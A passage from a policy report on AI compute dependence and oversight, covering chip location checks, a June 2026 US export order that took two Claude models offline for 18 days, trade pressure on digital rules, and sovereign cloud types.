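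No public evidence shows that the H20 had a remote shutdown function, and the Chip Security Act calls for proof of location, which can be provided without a shutdown function. China also had a commercial reason to make its companies nervous about American chips, since it wants them to buy from Huawei. But the worry was reasonable, because a chip that reports to a company's server abroad and takes updates from that company gives it a means of access to the chip, regardless of its intentions.

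The key inside each chip only lets it prove its identity. Nvidia also holds signing keys for its firmware, the basic software that runs on the chip, and the chip rejects firmware without a valid signature. Someone who controlled the signing keys could in principle write an update that slowed or disabled the accelerators. The operator could refuse to install it, but would then miss the security fixes in the same update.

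The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It contrasts this with the Clipper Chip of the 1990s, an encryption device with a built-in way for American police to read messages. This is a reasonable answer to Americans who fear surveillance by their own government, but it is less reassuring to the governments of Brazil or Malaysia, because an American company would hold the data and an American court could order the company to hand it over.

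A host state could ask to share control of the chips. If designers ever added a shutdown function, it could require signatures from both the designer and the host government, so that neither could use it alone. The host's regulator might also use location checks to test an operator's claim that the tax returns never leave the country. Both ideas depend on the designer's cooperation, and a mid-sized state would probably have to bargain for it together with others.

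### After the last shipment

If the United States stopped all sales of accelerators to the example state, the state would still have its existing 10,000. If 5% broke down each year and the state could not replace them, about 8,600 would still work after three years. If the world's AI compute grew 3.3-fold a year over the same period, it would be 36 times as large, and the state's share would have fallen to roughly a fortieth of what it was.

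A ban on chip exports to the state would severely harm its researchers and AI companies but affect the tax authority much less. The authority's model would keep scoring tax returns on its existing machines, whereas a cloud operator could stop that work within minutes by suspending the authority's account. After an export ban, problems would develop gradually as parts ran out, security updates stopped and new models needed more computing power than the old machines could provide.

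A ban on chip exports would hardly change the regulator's power to audit, since the state could easily set aside the few accelerators it needs. Halting a model takes no new chips, although a shortage could make a halt more disruptive by leaving the authority with nowhere to run a replacement. A government that fears a ban might also soften its AI rules to avoid one, but that would result from trade pressure, and chips would be only one of several things the supplier state could threaten to withhold.

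This assessment would change if a supplier could remotely disable chips after delivery. It would then have the same immediate control as a cloud operator, even over a data centre with a domestic owner and staff and its own power plant. The evidence suggests that ordinary accelerators do not currently have this capability, so keeping it out of future ones, or sharing the keys, would probably protect a host state better than trying to build a chip industry.

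The conditions on sales are a more immediate concern because they can hinder the host's oversight. Suppose a Chinese developer's chatbot becomes popular in Malaysia, and the Malaysian regulator wants the company to run it on machines in Johor, where officials can inspect the logs and enforce a court order. The regulator could still test the model if the weights are public, since a test needs far fewer than 760 chips. But serving millions of users might take more, and the data centre would then need an American licence to accept the developer as a customer. If BIS refused, the developer could continue serving Malaysians from China, where Malaysian officials cannot enter the data centre.

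## The June 2026 US order that cut off two Claude models

American export law covers software and technology as well as chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to order that foreigners be stopped from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as apparently the first export control on specific AI models.

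### From release to shutdown and back

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Taking part was voluntary, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, for finding and fixing security flaws in their own systems.

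US officials then cited a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. One of them told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that barred it from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

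Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A cloud service may know a customer's card number and internet address, but neither shows the user's nationality. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, while its older models kept running.

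| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Approved Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on a government-approved list |
| From 1 July | The public | The same US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

The list of 26 June came with a second letter from Lutnick. The letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted the listed organisations' foreign employees. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the French government's security experts could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

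### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never sent one this broad.

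Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second ground justifies a ban on users in Canada or Japan, and Mayer Brown know of no precedent for using it worldwide.

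The bigger legal problem is whether using a model counts as an export. Giving a foreigner the weights probably does. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets only an answer, not the weights or the source code. The department had for years treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The essay also considers the government's likely reply that access to a model might eventually give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers. The essay responds by comparing AI models with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but this is difficult, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt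 that version. The comparison works well for an ordinary user and less well for a company sending millions of questions to copy the model, but the order treated both alike.

Legion, a legal-technology start-up that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. By then, four members of Congress had asked him for the evidence behind the order, the conditions for lifting it, and whether he had followed the 2018 Act's consultation procedure for interim controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). S&P Global reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that letters imposing such controls did not require one.

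### What Anthropic did to get the models back

The government has not published a list of conditions. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). In his letter of 26 June, he said that suitable safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, but he gave no details.

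Anthropic is more specific. It trained a new filter against the method that had worried officials, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it. For models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic also promised to:

- give US agencies earlier access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them;
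- tell the government quickly about significant ways around the safeguards or patterns of misuse;
- provide computing capacity for government testing and research.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic and the government had been doing for nearly two years, so it is unclear how much Lutnick had demanded. Still, the US government ended the episode with better access for its auditors, without needing a new law. Anthropic made these promises only to the US government, so AISI and the EU's AI Office gained nothing directly.

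Other developers probably noticed the order. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. In July Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process.

### What regulators and defenders abroad lost

In early June, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing that access days later. This overstates the loss a little, because ENISA had only an offer. When Agence Europe reported the offer, a source at ENISA said nothing had yet been confirmed.

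The talks continued. ENISA was due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 18 June, as arranged before the order (Landauro, *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic on Thursday, EU Commission says*, 2026). On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that the invitation had still not led to "effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026), and ENISA did not begin testing until September.

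The controls were in force for only 18 days of the roughly three-month wait, so they cannot explain most of it. But they may have continued to affect access after they ended, since Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government after 30 June over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

Britain was better placed because AISI had already tested the models, so British officials knew something about what they could do. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The order could still interrupt further testing.

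The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The phrase comes from an unnamed source in the *Telegraph*, but DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) also reports that the United States rejected a British request for an exemption. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, officials had indicated that any relaxation would probably be global, but the first one, on 26 June, applied only to American organisations.

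Canada's government had received access to Mythos earlier in June (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, 2026). After Canada lost that access, Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere would benefit if customers responded by looking for alternatives to US models.

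The order also cut off people who protect computer systems in other countries. More than 170 technology executives complained in an open letter that the government was taking away cyber defenders' strongest tools. The loss of knowledge matters more for oversight. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. A regulator that has never tested a model will also struggle to write sensible rules for it.

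European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) also reports that the Commission thought existing EU laws could help Europe manage such risks on its own terms. Those laws could not help much in June, because the AI Office's powers to demand access to a model or restrict it did not start until August.

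### A kill switch, or a safety measure?

Many European politicians saw the order as proof that the United States could switch off their technology. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called it a clear "kill switch", and President Macron said France would not buy models that somebody could turn off overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, also concludes that the United States can cut allied users off from a leading model overnight.

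The United States cut off two Claude models with a single letter on a Friday afternoon, and no foreign government could prevent it or, in Britain's case, get an exemption. But the episode doesn't show that the United States would cut off an ally to win a dispute, or how well a more selective ban would work. Developers might find it easier to ban one country's customers than all foreign nationals, because billing addresses are easier to check than passports.

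Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the "kill switch" label in *The Anthropic episode*. He argues that the government probably wanted the models offline for everyone and used the only legal tool it had ready. It reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily, including for Americans. Export law offered no obvious way to ban Americans from using an American model at home. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and no US agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against an unsafe drug. On this view, the order singled out foreigners because it relied on export law, which restricts foreign access.

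Transformer reaches much the same conclusion and calls the result an arbitrary licensing regime. That reading explains the first two weeks, when Americans lost the models along with everyone else, better than it explains 26 June, when American organisations got Mythos 5 back and allied governments did not. That difference may have had a harmless reason too, since US officials can vet an American power company more easily than a foreign one.

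Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the two were fighting over the designation in court. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the models' risks. The pressure on OpenAI in June is slight evidence that he was right, or at least that Anthropic was not the only target.

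If Christakis and Transformer are right about the motive, the US government used one of the powers of oversight when it halted a model it thought unsafe. Its order stopped Fable 5 everywhere within hours, whereas the European Commission could at most have had the model withdrawn from the European market. If the model had been as dangerous as officials feared, the order would have made people in Italy and Malaysia safer in a way their own governments could not have. In this respect, dependence on an American developer may have helped them.

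However, they had no part in the decision. They did not see the evidence, could not appeal, and did not know when the ban would end. They would be equally powerless if the US government decided to leave a dangerous model running.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and open procedure based on technical evidence. It said that this order did not meet that standard and that the problem officials had found did not justify a recall. After the controls ended, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

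Anthropic had an interest in criticising the order, which had taken its best products off the market, but people without that interest made similar criticisms. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which favours strict AI regulation, called the order "hasty and uninformed". RUSI contrasts the AI Act, a published law that sets out the AI Office's powers, with the US executive order of 2 June, which relies on a classified threshold to decide which models the government should see first.

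The AI Act normally gives developers at least ten working days to respond, during which an attacker could do a lot of damage, but it makes an exception for urgent cases. The US government could similarly have acted first and published its reasons within a few days. Instead, it took 18 days to lift the order and never published its evidence.

### Local data centres and local weights

Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic research institute ifo, responded to the order by calling for more European data centres, chip factories and energy infrastructure. None of these would have kept Fable 5 running in Europe, because the order applied to two models and did not restrict chips or data centres. Anthropic's older models remained available throughout, including to foreigners. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, also lost Fable 5.

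It made no difference which cloud operator hosted the model either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all offered Fable 5 on their platforms, and Anthropic had to restore it there too. If a European company had offered it from a data centre in Frankfurt, Anthropic would still have had to cut off that company's European customers.

If the example state had instead had a copy of Fable 5's weights on its own servers before 12 June, the copy would have kept running after Anthropic disabled its service, unless it needed regular permission from the company to run. Anthropic could no longer have sent updates or technical help without a licence, and the US government could have put pressure on any American company operating the servers. But a state with its own servers and staff could probably have continued using the model, at some legal risk.

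It would have had trouble getting the copy. Developers guard their weights closely. Giving them to a foreign government is also much more clearly an export than answering a question, so the US government could have blocked the transfer on firmer legal ground than it had in June.

Models with published weights avoid both problems, because users already have them and American export rules exempt widely available software. The state would have had to accept a weaker model, though. It could also use a domestic developer's model, but Mishcon de Reya note that no British model matches Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Compute matters in the long run, because a country needs a great deal of it to train a leading model. Fuest's proposal makes sense as a plan for the 2030s, if Europe also finds the developers.

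The June order would have caused the tax authority little trouble. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so hardly any ministry could have built an essential service around it, and one that had could have gone back to an older Claude model that evening. An order against a model the authority had used for two years would be much more disruptive. Carney's advice to diversify would help in that case, provided the second model came from a developer in another country or had published weights. A second American model would protect the authority from an order against Anthropic alone, but the Commerce Department could send the same letter to OpenAI.

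## Trade pressure and whether dependent governments regulate less

A state that needs foreign compute may soften its AI rules, or never propose them, because it fears tariffs, sanctions or a loss of service. The June order was not an attempt to make another country change its rules, but a government that saw how quickly the two models became unavailable might hesitate before fining an American developer.

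Suppose the example state's parliament is considering a bill to fine developers for false disclosures. Ministers think the bill is worth €50 million a year to the public. They also see a 10% chance that the United States would retaliate, at a cost of €1 billion to the state's exporters. The expected loss is €100 million, so they drop the bill. At a 3% chance, the expected loss would be €30 million and they would keep it. This can happen without any threat, which makes the effect hard to observe.

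### Surveillance, denial and tariffs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of this kind of power. Global networks tend to grow unevenly, until a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state can use a hub against other countries if it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and suitable institutions at home. The state can then collect information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect").

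One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions that American politicians had pushed for.

In AI, CLOUD Act warrants and intelligence collection are forms of surveillance, and the June order was a form of denial. Neither changes another country's laws unless the supplier state attaches a condition. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, makes this bargaining central to his definition of weaponized interdependence, in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain an advantage over others.

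A tariff threat relies on the size of the importing country's market and doesn't require control of a hub. Even if the example state replaced every foreign chip and cloud operator, the United States could still impose tariffs on that state's cars and wine. Compute sovereignty can therefore protect a government's rules against threats to withdraw compute, but hardly at all against threats of tariffs, and most of the public threats over digital rules have been about tariffs.

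### American threats over European digital rules

The main targets of trade pressure are the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power, and its Digital Services Act, which deals with online content. Both apply to several of the companies that supply Europe's AI, though neither is an AI law.

In August 2025 President Trump promised to "stand up to Countries that attack our incredible American Tech Companies". He threatened export curbs as well as tariffs, Newsday reports. His post mentioned chips, so the threat covered compute as well as trade. The European Commission replied the next day that it had a "sovereign right" to regulate technology companies in the EU, according to The Journal's *EU hits back at Trump's latest tariff threat* (2025). A Commission spokesman said digital rules had never been part of the talks on that summer's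 trade deal, Tech Policy Press reports.

That December the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists some of the companies the office named, including SAP, DHL and the AI developer Mistral. In April 2026 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever" (quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). The threats may have helped bring about those discussions.

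US trade pressure did not stop the European Commission from enforcing the Digital Markets Act, under which it fined Google €890 million on 23 July 2026. Trump announced a trade investigation the next day and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Greer had already told Axios that "we're not going to let Europe control the global regulation of our companies" (Axios, 2026, *Trump escalates EU tech fight with new tariff threat*). As of 27 July, the United States had not formally opened the investigation, according to TrendForce (2026).

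Fear of retaliation could still have made the fine smaller. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and Google's fine was less than 0.3% of Alphabet's turnover of more than €300 billion. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a low fine might just reflect how serious the Commission thought the offence was. The public record does not show how much the Commission would have fined a company from a country that made no threats.

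### Canada's digital services tax

Canada gave in much more visibly. It had planned a 3% tax on large technology companies' annual digital revenue from Canadian users above $20 million, backdated to 2022. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payment was due, Trump called the tax a "blatant attack" and broke off trade talks because of it (Zawya).

On Sunday Canada cancelled the tax "in anticipation of a mutually beneficial comprehensive trade arrangement", according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025). Canada and the United States aimed for a deal by 21 July. More than a year later they had none, and Prime Minister Carney promised to match new American tariffs "dollar for dollar", according to AFP's *US, Canada fail to reach trade pact to avert Trump tariffs* (2026).

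Domestic causes explain little of Canada's decision to drop its digital services tax. Legree (2026), in *Carney shuts down idea of reviving digital services tax*, reports that Carney defended the decision in September 2026 by saying that such taxes "impact affordability". But prices had not changed over the weekend in June 2025 when Canada dropped the tax, and his own finance ministry had given the trade talks as the reason.

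Carney resisted some American demands. The Canadian Press' *Carney says he won’t backtrack on digital services tax* (2026) reports that he ended talks in August 2026 partly because American demands over online content rules would have made it harder to protect Canadian culture, including the French language. A government may well give up a tax to save its exports but keep a rule that its voters care about more.

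The Canadian case is strong evidence that a trade threat can defeat a digital policy, but weak evidence about the effect of relying on foreign compute. Trump threatened Canada's exports, so Canada would have faced the same choice even if all its data centres had been domestic.

### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain's Labour government came to office in 2024 planning a narrow bill that would have required developers of large language models to submit them to AISI for testing. According to Tech Monitor, the government delayed the bill to align with the United States and avoid deterring AI companies from expanding in Britain. In March 2025 Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, warned that the delay might reflect efforts to move closer to the Trump administration (Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*).

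The United States made no public threat before the delay, so if foreign pressure mattered, it was probably because ministers anticipated it. Wanting investment is also different from fearing punishment, though depending on the same companies can lead to both.

The government later gave domestic reasons for delay. In 2025 it postponed the bill again to add rules on copyright, which British musicians and publishers were fighting over with technology companies. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his argument that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading model there anyway. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said the minister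 was overstating the law.

Even if Narayan were right, his argument would apply only to models built in Britain. Most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee lists ten gaps in British AI oversight, including the lack of legal powers to access models and halt their deployment, and wants Britain to respond to its dependence by legislating. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, by contrast, wants countries to agree on common principles before Britain passes its own law, and has set no timetable for a bill (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

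Britain's tax record also makes simple fear of Washington a poor explanation. Britain has charged a 2% digital services tax since 2020, and according to PBS, the tax was still in place in June 2026, when Trump was threatening 100% tariffs over such taxes.

### The postponed duties in the AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. The change became law in July 2026. Duties for stand-alone systems, which were due to start in August 2026, will now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for systems inside other products will start on 2 August 2028.

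According to Hogan Lovells, the two causes were that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that the EU was under considerable geopolitical pressure to lighten its digital rules. PYMNTS reports that a senior EU official told the *Financial Times* the Commission had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible changes to the Act, which is some evidence of direct American involvement. To Vima reports that large technology companies had also lobbied for a delay.

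The missing standards were a real problem because a hospital supplier would have had to guess which tests would satisfy the law. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the postponement was the wish to have standards and guidelines ready first.

The choice of duties to postpone also suggests that domestic costs mattered at least as much as American pressure. The delayed duties, which cover high-risk systems, apply to a great many European companies. The rules for general-purpose models fall most heavily on American developers, so the Commission would have had good reason to postpone those first if it had mainly wanted to please Washington. But the AI Office gained its powers over those developers on schedule on 2 August, nine days after Trump's threat over the Google fine, and sent its first requests that month. Cooley notes that the amendment also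 added new prohibited practices. American pressure may still have played a part, because American companies sell high-risk systems too.

### What a large market can demand, and a small one

South Korea also passed an AI law while depending on American accelerators. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. American pressure could explain this leniency, since Greer told Congress in April that he hoped for "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU on digital rules (The Korea Times (2026)). But the same fines apply to South Korean developers, whom the government had reason to protect.

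Governments that depend on foreign suppliers can regulate them because the suppliers want to sell to customers in those countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls Europe's version of this influence the Brussels Effect. According to the Portulans Institute's summary, global companies often find it more efficient to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a different product for each market.

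The effect depends on market size because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a developer must spend €20 million a year on tests, documents and staff to comply with a new AI law, however many customers it has in the country. It would comply in the EU, where it earns €2 billion a year, but leave the example state, where it earns €10 million.

The state could do better by copying the EU's requirements. The developer has already done most of the work to meet them, and if the extra cost is €1 million it will stay. Alternatively, ten such states could pass one law together, so that the developer would have to weigh €100 million of profit against the same €20 million cost. Either way, the state would lose some freedom, because it would have to take the EU's rules as they are or compromise with nine neighbours. The resulting rules might not cover the problem with its tax model.

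Portulans Institute wants dependent states to pool other strengths as well as compute. It scores the EU and India as strong in making rules and weak in production, and Taiwan as the reverse. It answers the objection that a group of dependent states is still dependent by saying that shared compute need only keep critical services running long enough to negotiate. Shared compute would reduce what the ministers in the earlier example stood to lose from a withdrawn service, but it would not help their exporters.

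Sharing testers costs small states less than sharing data centres. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A state that accepted would learn more about the models it buys.

### Do states with their own compute do better?

The United States has most of the world's AI compute but weaker legal powers to audit models than the EU, because its testing before release is voluntary. US agencies have still had earlier access to models, and they halted Fable 5 within hours. Their advantage came mostly from their authority over the developer rather than over the machines.

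China has stronger formal controls. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities can also stop transactions. Portulans Institute reports that in January 2026 they blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Singapore-incorporated start-up with Chinese origins, and ordered the companies to unwind the deal. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the security assessments detect dangerous abilities, since a large part of their purpose is to enforce political limits on the answers Chinese users get from chatbots.

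Neither system does much for people in other countries. The Chinese rules do not cover services that companies offer only abroad, and foreign governments were the last to regain access to Mythos 5 after the American halt. A compute-rich state can oversee more of the world's AI, but it will put its own security and industry first.

US priorities can change with an election. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. The EU hopes that a weakened Trump will make a global AI agreement more likely (*Financial Times*, as summarised by Uuk).

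### Pressure from domestic champions

A government with its own AI industry has a different reason to regulate developers lightly. In November 2023, as EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. France hoped that Mistral, then seven months old, would catch up with the American developers. Mistral lobbied against the rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders.

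France and its allies won only part of what they wanted. The Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models but made them lighter for many models with published weights, the kind Mistral was releasing at the time. Mistral had gained from arguments about European independence, but in February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that made the large American cloud provider an investor.

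The influence of Mistral's lobbying is hard to separate from that of the French government's own beliefs. President Macron argued that Europe should not regulate technologies it would then no longer produce, and he might have thought so without Mistral. American developers also wanted lighter rules, but France did not need a tariff threat to oppose strict ones. In July 2025, Mistral, ASML and Airbus were among dozens of European companies that asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

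Having a leading domestic AI company can also make a government more vulnerable to foreign pressure. The US trade office could threaten Mistral in December 2025 because Mistral sells its services in the United States. A country with no AI exporter cannot be pressured this way, though it has other vulnerabilities.

### What would show a causal effect

To show that dependence on foreign compute weakens regulation, a researcher would need to compare similar governments that face the same pressure but depend on foreign compute to different degrees. If dependence does weaken regulation, the more dependent governments would retreat further, especially on rules that hurt the supplier country's companies. None of the three retreats allows anything close to that comparison.

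| Retreat | Foreign pressure | Other likely causes | Was compute at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's tax, 2025 | Explicit threat two days earlier | Few | No, the threat was tariffs |
| Britain's AI bill, since 2025 | No public threat | Investment, copyright | Possibly, through companies' plans to expand |
| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | General threats over digital rules | Missing standards, lobbying | Partly, through the 2025 threat of export curbs |

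If fear of tariffs had been holding governments back, they should have grown bolder after the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs in 2026. The Next Web (2026) calls his tariff weapon "partly unloaded", because it was unclear which law would let him impose a sweeping new levy. The EU fined Google, but it had already fined Apple and Meta the year before the ruling. Canada did not restore its tax, and Britain did not bring forward its bill. By July, however, Trump was imposing new tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, so governments had little time to feel safe.

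Section 301 is slower because it requires an investigation, but the United States has used it against digital rules before. In July 2025 it opened an investigation into Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments along with ethanol, deforestation and other matters. A year later it held hearings on what action to take (USTR's *Public Hearing on Proposed Responsive Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2026)). A researcher could track whether Brazil changes its digital rules before a decision, although the mixture of complaints would make the cause of any change hard to identify.

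Looking only at public threats also biases the result. The United States has no need to threaten a government that drops its plans early, so the visible disputes mostly involve governments willing to resist, such as the EU. The effect could be strongest in small states that never drafted a bill. To find it there, researchers would need interviews with officials or the ministries' own papers, and governments seldom release those papers while they are still negotiating.

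## What sovereign clouds and national data centres change

Governments are already trying to become less dependent on foreign providers, without waiting for such evidence. Many are buying sovereign clouds, which are cloud services designed to limit foreign control or marketed as doing so, and some are funding national data centres and domestic models. They mostly want to protect data and keep services running. A tax authority could achieve both and still not know why its model flags the wrong people, so a separate question is whether each purchase helps the state audit, halt or regulate AI.

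### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

In a July 2026 survey of products sold as sovereign AI, Meinhardt and colleagues sort the clouds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer into three types. In the first, the US company still owns and runs the data centre but adds software controls, such as limits on where data may go. In the second, a local company runs the US company's technology. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. Clouds of the third type are disconnected from the US company's worldwide network, and sometimes from the internet. Vetted local staff manage them on the customer's premises or at another secure site.

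Meinhardt and colleagues do not estimate how long each type would run if its American supplier withdrew. The table's last column and parts of the others are inferred from how each type works.

| Type | Who can hold the keys | Who installs updates | Who can shut it down | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by the hyperscaler, with added controls | Customer | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Can stop within minutes |
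| Run by a local partner | Customer or partner | Partner, using the hyperscaler's code | Partner | Keeps running without new updates |
| Isolated | Customer | Vetted local staff, using the supplier's code | Customer | Keeps running without new updates, probably for longest |

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* describes the situation in the middle row, where the service continues but no longer gets updates or security patches. Nobody can predict how long that would be tolerable, because attackers might find a serious flaw the next week or the next year. An isolated cloud can run unpatched for longer, since an attacker would first have to get inside.

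The first type hardly improves oversight. If the tax authority holds its own encryption keys, its stored returns are safer, but the regulator learns nothing more about the model. The hyperscaler also remains subject to American orders. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, but they could lose.

A local partner makes a halt more certain, because a French judge can order the French company whose staff run the machines to stop them, without any American company's cooperation. The partner also gives the customer's data some protection from US courts, though this may be incomplete if the partner has American customers of its own. The regulator's access to the model stays the same. If the tax authority used a closed American model through S3NS, the developer would still decide what a tester could see, and an export order like the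 one of June 2026 would still apply to the developer.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two types. It is physically and logically separate from Amazon's other data centres. Only EU residents located in the EU operate it, and Amazon plans to require EU citizenship later. But Amazon owns the whole service through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower than that of the partner-run clouds. A German court could order the local staff to stop a customer's model, and they could presumably do so without help from Amazon's headquarters. An American court could also order the parent company to use its control over the subsidiaries, and the same staff might then have to choose between obeying their employer and obeying European law.

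### Isolated clouds and the agencies that use them

Isolated clouds mainly serve defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. Amazon provides one for British intelligence agencies, and the local company DNeX operates isolated systems in Malaysia. Many others are classified. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some isolated clouds are, and warn that many European defence agencies could still be vulnerable to a foreign shutdown because they rely heavily on Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

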